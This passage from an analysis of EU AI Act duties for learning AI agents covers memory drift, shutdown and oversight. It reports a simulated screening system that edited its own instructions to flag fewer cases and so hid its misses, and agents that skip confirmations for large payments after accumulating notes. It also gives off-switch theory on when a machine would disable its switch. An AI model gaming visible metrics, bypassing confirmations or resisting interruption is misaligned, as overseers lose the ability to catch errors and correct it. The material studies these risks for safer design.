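It can still be hard to tell whether a routine change is a substantial modification. In one of CERRE's examples, a retailer regularly retrains its hiring tool on the latest twelve months of applications, which may change how well the tool performs for different demographic groups. In another, the retailer changes the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cut-off without altering the code or the training data. CERRE does not decide either case and calls for guidance with examples. The twelve-month window is also a form of decay, since it discards older applications that might have slowed the drift.

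A change to one system can also affect another that nobody has modified. CERRE describes a hospital where one vendor's system estimates the risk of surgery and another vendor's system uses that estimate to set its alarm thresholds. A planned update to the first system may be permissible by itself but still make the second less reliable.

Article 72 requires providers to monitor how their systems perform after release. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) recommends that providers of agents regularly save snapshots of each agent's memory, tools and rules, and compare its behaviour with that of the version they originally assessed. Drift beyond a set threshold would trigger a reassessment. The paper notes that the EU's general test for modified products suits separate software updates better than continuous change. It also describes the Act's requirements as already binding, but the high-risk requirements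 do not apply until the dates above.

Monitoring works poorly if it detects only one kind of error. In *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, Akhtyamov (2026) simulated a lender's screening system that could edit its own instructions but not its model. Staff reviewed every case the system flagged but only 5% of those it cleared, so they saw its false alarms but few of its misses. The system then had to adapt to a change in the rules for flagging. When it adopted any edit that reduced the visible errors, many edits just made it flag fewer cases. In 49 of 90 runs, it ended up missing more than 10% of the cases it should have flagged.

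In a second version, every edit had to pass a test on past cases before the system adopted it. The system adopted 144 of 7,449 proposed edits, and none increased its errors on a separate set of past cases. The test depended on a human anchor because a person had to write out the new rule so the software could relabel the old cases. With the old labels, the test rejected every edit. Simple programs stood in for the language models, so the simulation supports testing changes this way but doesn't show how well a real agent would propose them. For the hiring tool, the equivalent would be to assess some rejected applicants as well as those on the shortlist.

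### Whether a growing memory counts as learning

Suppose the hiring tool is an agent whose model never changes. It writes notes on the recruiters' decisions and reads them before it ranks the next applicants. Article 15(4)'s duty on feedback loops covers this agent only if it "continues to learn".

An argument in Osmond and Jego's *Mind The Gap* (2026) supports a narrow reading. They argue that software which retrieves stored text and places it in the model's input has not learned anything, because the model's parameters stay the same. In their view, rules that required re-certification because such a system was evolving would regulate something that does not exist. They are criticising other official definitions of agents, but their argument would also apply to Article 15(4). *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) also describes continual learning as typically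 requiring changes to the parameters.

The European Commission's *Recital 128* page, which gives part of the reasoning behind the Act, suggests a wider reading of "learn", explaining it as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". Experiments by Liang and colleagues on skipped confirmations showed that an agent's notes can change its behaviour in this way. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a robot controller that requests expert help when needed and stores the corrections. Its parameters stay fixed, but each addition to its memory changes its behaviour, so the developers recalibrate the threshold for requesting help after every update.

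Usage among engineers and lawyers is consistent with this reading. *Learning on the Job* (2026) calls a fixed model with an external memory a form of continual learning. *Spotlight on agentic AI*, a commentary by the law firm Bristows, includes the accumulation of memory in "adaptiveness", a term from the Act's definition of an AI system. However, that definition is a separate provision, and a system that is adaptive under it does not necessarily meet the condition in Article 15(4).

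*AI Agents Under EU Law* treats retrieval as normal operation if the provider foresaw, tested and documented it, but treats changes to the model's weights after release as possible substantial modifications. It counts a lasting memory that gradually shifts an agent's behaviour among the hardest cases.

The wider reading seems more convincing, at least for memories that the agent writes itself. The Act regulates the whole system, including its memory, even though Osmond and Jego are right that the model has not changed. The agent's notes are also outputs that become inputs, which is almost exactly what Article 15(4) describes. A collection of documents that only people update is different, because the agent's outputs do not enter it.

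The choice of reading has less effect on the rest of the Act. Under the narrow reading, neither the duty on feedback loops nor the exception for learning systems would apply to the agent. The provider would then have to rely on the general definition of substantial modification, which also excludes changes foreseen in the first assessment. Under either reading, all high-risk systems must be as resilient as possible to errors that arise from their interaction with people.

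The official guidance of 2026 does not resolve the question. The May draft covers which systems are high-risk, and Digital Watch's *EU publishes draft guidance on high-risk AI classification under AI Act* reported that the Commission planned to issue guidance on the obligations for those systems later. CERRE reports that the EU's AI Office is also preparing guidelines on substantial modification.

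### What the flexible wording gains and loses

The Act does not require decay or a human anchor. *RADE* (2026), a proposed framework for deploying language models, recommends that lasting memories have rules for retention, expiry and deletion, and a record of where each item came from.

Leaving the method open has advantages. A compulsory decay rule could remove facts that an agent still needs, as apparently happened with dates in MemArchitect. The best anchor also varies, since a hiring tool might need blind assessments while an email agent needs the user's exact instructions. Even a sensible numerical limit can block a correct repair. Akhtyamov's test allowed an edit to spoil at most 0.5% of previously correct answers, and this ruled out the right repair in half the runs of the hardest version of one type of rule change.

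The disadvantage is that a weak safeguard may be difficult to challenge. A provider could have a second model check the tool's rankings and call this appropriate mitigation, even if both models made the same mistakes. The meaning of "biased" is also open to dispute. A ranking that repeatedly disadvantages one group is clearly biased, but a note that misstates an applicant's qualifications may be only an error, which the general duty on resilience would cover instead.

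Harmonised standards could make the duty more definite, because a provider that follows them is presumed to comply. Data Protection Report found in May 2026 that drafts of three standards were available, on risk management, cybersecurity and quality management, but most standards were still in preparation. Without a standard for feedback loops, the provider of a hiring tool would choose its own safeguard and assess for itself whether it was good enough.

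## Halting a loop, and what a halt leaves in place

The stop button that the AI Act requires is of little use if a system has reason to work around it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked in *The Off-Switch Game* when a machine that tries to serve a person would do best to let her stop it. The answer depends on how uncertain the machine is about what she wants, and a feedback loop can change that uncertainty.

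### When it pays to wait for permission

In the game, a robot considers an action that is worth U to a person. The robot has only an estimate of U. The person can't write down all her preferences, but she can judge this action when she sees it. The robot may act at once, which yields U, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It may also announce its plan and wait while she either allows the action or switches the robot off. If she always judges correctly, she allows the action only when U is positive. Waiting is then worth at least as much as the better of the other two options:

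E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Here E is the average over the robot's uncertainty. The inequality holds because waiting keeps the good outcomes and replaces the bad ones with 0.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an email agent wants to delete a folder. It estimates a 70% chance that deletion would be worth 10 to the user and a 30% chance that it would be worth −20, because the folder contains something she needs. Deleting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. Asking first is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. The difference of 6 is the expected loss that her veto prevents.

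That advantage shrinks as the agent becomes more certain. At 99% confidence, deleting is worth 9.7 and asking is worth 9.9, and at 100% they are worth the same. If the robot's estimate of U follows a bell curve with a mean of 1, the advantage of waiting falls from 0.40 when the standard deviation is 2 to 0.083 when it is 1 and 0.004 when it is 0.5.

People also make mistakes. If the user gives the wrong answer one time in ten, asking is still worth 5.7 at 70% confidence, far more than deleting at once. But at 99% confidence, asking is worth 8.9, less than the 9.7 from deleting at once. With these numbers, the agent does better to delete without asking once its confidence passes 94.7%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car taking a toddler to preschool with no adult on board, which should not let the child switch it off. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025)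 proves that when the person is imperfectly rational, the robot will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain about the person's preferences.

A feedback loop can carry an agent past such a threshold without any new evidence. Suppose the email agent starts at 70% and finds three notes, each recording that an earlier deletion drew no complaint. If it treats each note as doubling the odds that deleting is safe, its confidence rises to 94.9%, and it stops asking. But if all three notes derive from one occasion when the user hadn't noticed the deletion, the true chance is still 70%, and the agent has given up an option worth 5.7 for one worth 1.

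A robot can also be too uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has. A robot less certain than that has a stronger reason to wait, but its work is less valuable, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise describes a balance between a robot too certain to accept correction and one too uncertain to be efficient.

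### When approval becomes routine

Waiting also loses its value if the person stops paying attention. For an estimate that follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive

advantage of waiting = σ² × r − |μ| × c

Here r measures how strongly the person's chance of allowing an action rises with its value to her, and c is the chance that she overrides the robot's best guess. For someone who approves everything, r is 0. If the robot expects the action to be good, c is 0 too, so waiting is worth no more than acting. For someone who presses the switch at random, r is still 0 but c is not, so waiting does harm.

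In the email example, a user who approves every request reduces the value of asking from 7 to 1. If she properly checks one request in ten and approves the rest unread, asking is worth 0.1 × 7 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.6. The agent still asks and she still answers, so a log of approvals would look the same as if she had read every request. If she reads more of the requests when there are fewer of them, fewer requests could therefore provide more protection.

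The game is limited to a single decision, in which the person's choice is the robot's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, gather that information and then decide for itself. The theory also describes what a well-designed agent would have reason to do, but present-day agents do not necessarily choose by calculating expected values. In the experiments of Liang and colleagues, a user's waiver of confirmation for one small chore was enough to make some models skip confirmation for large payments.

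### Whether interruptions distort learning

A system that learns under human supervision may also learn from being stopped. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong describe a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and then someone shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. Going outside therefore appears to be worth about 0.5, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owners wanted the boxes brought in.

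Whether this happens depends on how the robot learns. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods that keep a running estimate of the long-term reward from each action. After every step, they move the estimate towards different targets:

Q-learning: reward + γ × value of the best next action

Sarsa: reward + γ × value of the next action taken

The factor γ makes later rewards count for less. Without this discount, and for a single trip, Q-learning assigns going outside a value of 1, because the best next action outside is to carry a box. Sarsa assigns it about 0.5, because half the time the next action is the forced shutdown. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning eventually learns the behaviour that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it. Sarsa does not, though a simple modification gives it the same property.

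The proof for Q-learning requires the robot to keep trying every action in every situation, which constant interruptions would prevent. The stop signal must therefore sometimes fail early on, with its reliability approaching 100% over time. That may be acceptable for a robot in the rain, but not for one about to hit someone.

Orseau and Armstrong warn that leaving interrupted runs out of the training data can introduce a bias of its own. Agent memories could have a similar problem. For example, if a system recorded an interrupted task as a failure, Simsek's success score would count that failure against every memory used in the task. Plans that people noticed and stopped would then lose influence relative to plans that nobody noticed.

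The two theories differ on whether a system should learn from being halted. In the off-switch game, the person's decision to switch the robot off is evidence that its action was bad. Orseau and Armstrong want the robot to learn nothing from the interruption, because they assume that its reward is already correct. This assumption is wrong if the reward caused the drift, as a reward for users' approval can. A system that learned nothing from the halt would then resume the same behaviour.

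### What different kinds of reversal undo

Restoring a system after a halt may reverse only some of the changes. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o replaced the model, but deleting a faulty lesson can leave its effects in other records.

| Measure | What it reverses | What it can leave in place |
|---|---|---|
| Restore old model weights | Changes made by training | Notes the newer model wrote, and the reward that shaped it |
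| Delete a memory | That memory's direct effect on later inputs | Lessons and task records that derive from it |
| Withdraw a permission | Nothing already done, but it prevents further use | The weights, the memory and the results of earlier actions |

*Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) divides an agent into five layers that can change: its original training, its later training for good behaviour, a written description of its own character, its memory, and any adjustments made to its weights during use. Overseers can read the description and compare versions line by line. They can also read the memory, but they can't tell how strongly each item will affect later decisions. They can see changes to the weights mainly through the agent's behaviour.

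To compare the layers, Tallam scores how much of a burden each places on overseers:

burden = rate of change × effect on other layers × (1 − reversibility) / (visibility + 0.05)

The scores are 0.02 for the self-description, 0.61 for memory and 0.90 for weight changes made during use. The inputs are Tallam's illustrative ratings, so the order depends on them. Tallam rates the reversibility of weight changes at only 0.10, which seems low for a developer that keeps saved copies. Raising it to 0.9 would cut their score to 0.10 and leave memory as the hardest layer to oversee.

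Tallam also tested a partial reversal. Tallam first used a description to instruct an agent running on GPT-4.1-mini to be careful and open about uncertainty. Tallam replaced this with a description calling for quick, decisive answers, then had a user repeatedly ask for speed and few caveats while the agent stored memories. Tallam then restored the original description but kept the memories. GPT-4.1 scored the agent's answers to five workplace problems, such as a suspicious payment, on a scale from 1 to 7.

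| Condition | Decisive style | Thoroughness | Awareness of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original description, no memory | 2.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited description, no memory | 7.0 | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| Edited description, with memory | 7.0 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Original description restored, memory kept | 5.4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The decisive style had risen by 5 points and was still 3.4 points above its starting level, so 68% of the change remained. On the other two measures, about 94% of the change remained. Anyone who checked only the description would have concluded the agent was back to normal.

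The test is small, with five tasks and one judge, and the cause of its result is less clear than Tallam suggests. The stored memories came from a user who said outright that speed mattered more to the team than completeness. An agent that had kept its careful description throughout might have stored the same requests and become just as hasty. The experiment did not include that comparison, so it shows that memory can outweigh a restored description, but not that the edited description had a lasting effect.

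Deleting the memory as well would have recreated the first condition exactly, since nothing else about the agent had changed. A complete rollback is harder in ordinary use, because an agent may have written files, sent messages or passed its notes to other agents. It also discards legitimate updates from the same period, such as a customer's new address, unless someone can separate them from the errors.

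Tallam mainly advises reviewing an agent as often as its deepest changing layer changes, and comparing its behaviour on fixed tasks with an earlier baseline. A quarterly review would be too slow for a memory that changes daily, because later work may already depend on an error by the time the review finds it. Tallam also recommends deciding separately whether an agent may act and whether it may change. A company could then interrupt the loop by freezing an agent's memory while the agent keeps answering customers.

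### Withdrawing autonomy by degrees

Overseers can also reduce an agent's autonomy without stopping it. *Pre-Action Risk-Graded Assurance for Agent Interactions* (Zagarella, 2026) proposes a rule under which an agent loses autonomy quickly and regains it slowly. The proposal is one person's draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. It has no formal standing there and expires on 25 February 2027.

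The levels of oversight for an agent carrying out tasks range from letting it act alone, through having it draft an action for a person to confirm, to making it wait until a person authorises the action. When a check on the agent's work fails, oversight immediately rises by one level. It falls by one level only after the share of passed checks has stayed above a threshold for a set number of rounds. Zagarella reasons that missing a safety problem is worse than supervising the agent unnecessarily for a while.

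A simple version with two levels shows how strongly such a rule separates reliable agents from unreliable ones. Suppose an agent needs confirmation after any failed check and regains its autonomy after 20 passes in a row. It then works alone only when its last 20 checks have all passed. If each check passes independently with probability s, the long-run share of time this happens is

s²⁰

An agent that passes 99% of its checks works alone 82% of the time. At 95% this falls to 36%, and at 80% to about 1%.

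But the rule relies on check results, which may not reflect the quality of the work. If an agent fails 20% of the time and the checker misses three-quarters of its failures, the agent appears to pass 95% of its checks. It then works alone 36% of the time, instead of the 1% it would if the checker caught every failure. Self-grades and routine approvals would be a poor basis for this rule. If the system counts each approval as a pass, a user who starts approving requests without reading them will receive fewer requests. The draft advises watching for an unexplained decline in the required level of oversight.

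The draft's two descriptions of the rule also conflict. In one, a single failure must raise the requirement immediately. In the other, the requirement rises only when the share of passes drops below the lower of two thresholds, and stays the same while the share is between them. After a long run of successes, one failure might leave the share above the lower threshold, so only the first version would raise the requirement. That version is safer when a single mistake could do serious harm, while the second would tolerate occasional false alarms.

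Raising the requirement does not repair whatever made the agent fail. An agent with a faulty memory could pass 20 checks on tasks that don't use that memory, regain its autonomy and then make the same mistake. Its developer would need to find and correct the cause while people are confirming the agent's actions.

### A delay at company scale

AI companies run a larger feedback loop, in which their models help develop the next models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower progress so that work on preventing risks could keep up. He announced two measures that Anthropic was taking on its own in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026).

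The first was a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the initial stage, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. According to the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), no incident prompted the decision, and the company wanted better protection for the model's weights and better alignment. The company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story published by WPXI. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and has fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

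The second measure is a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model for research that would make later models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and proposes that the law require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a model of AI progress to estimate the effects. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that the six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, which the group considers a slight underestimate. Research continues during the delay, so the loop keeps running. The 14-day wait would have a larger effect if Anthropic kept it up, because it would apply to each successive model. Lifland estimates that it would delay AI that fully automates AI research by a median of about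 two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by a median of about four weeks.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same forecasting model to estimate when superintelligence would arrive. The estimated delay was 37 days for a 14-day wait and 126 days for a 60-day wait. During each wait, researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly behind the new one. Because both sets of estimates come from one forecasting model, their agreement adds little confidence.

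Amodei describes six weeks as very substantial, since American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That is compatible with Lifland's estimate, because a company can lose much of its lead through a delay that hardly changes when dangerous capabilities arrive. The stated purpose of the delay was to make the next model safer, which neither figure measures. Whether that model is safer will depend on what the company fixes before training begins.

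The deeper disagreement is over how much time safety requires. Amodei believes developers can build AI safely and make the risks very small with the right choices. He considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, because it would forgo large benefits and could let authoritarian states build it first, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe safe development was impossible. Lifland thinks making the risks very small will take many years of slowdown. Since the American lead over China is much shorter than that, he wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international agreement. If China refused, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing the lead.

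Part of that lead may be less fragile than either position suggests. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. A slowdown in the United States would therefore slow Chinese developers somewhat too. This supports a unilateral delay longer than six weeks, but not the many years Lifland has in mind.

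Outsiders cannot confirm the present delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that only Anthropic knows when training was due to start and decides when its safeguards are good enough. The post says some delay probably did occur, because the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. After an earlier slowdown, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed predictable, verifiable pacing instead of ad hoc decisions.

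A waiting period would be easier to verify than a postponed start date. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a developer file a hash of each new version with an auditor. A hash is a short code computed from the model's exact weights, so even a small change to them would produce a different code. The developer could use that version only for safety testing until a set number of days had passed. The auditor could later compare the hash of a model in use with the filed one and check the filing date. The hash would not show whether staff had secretly used the model during the wait, or used a version they never filed. Detecting either would require access to the company's computers and records, which outside evaluators working inside the company might have.
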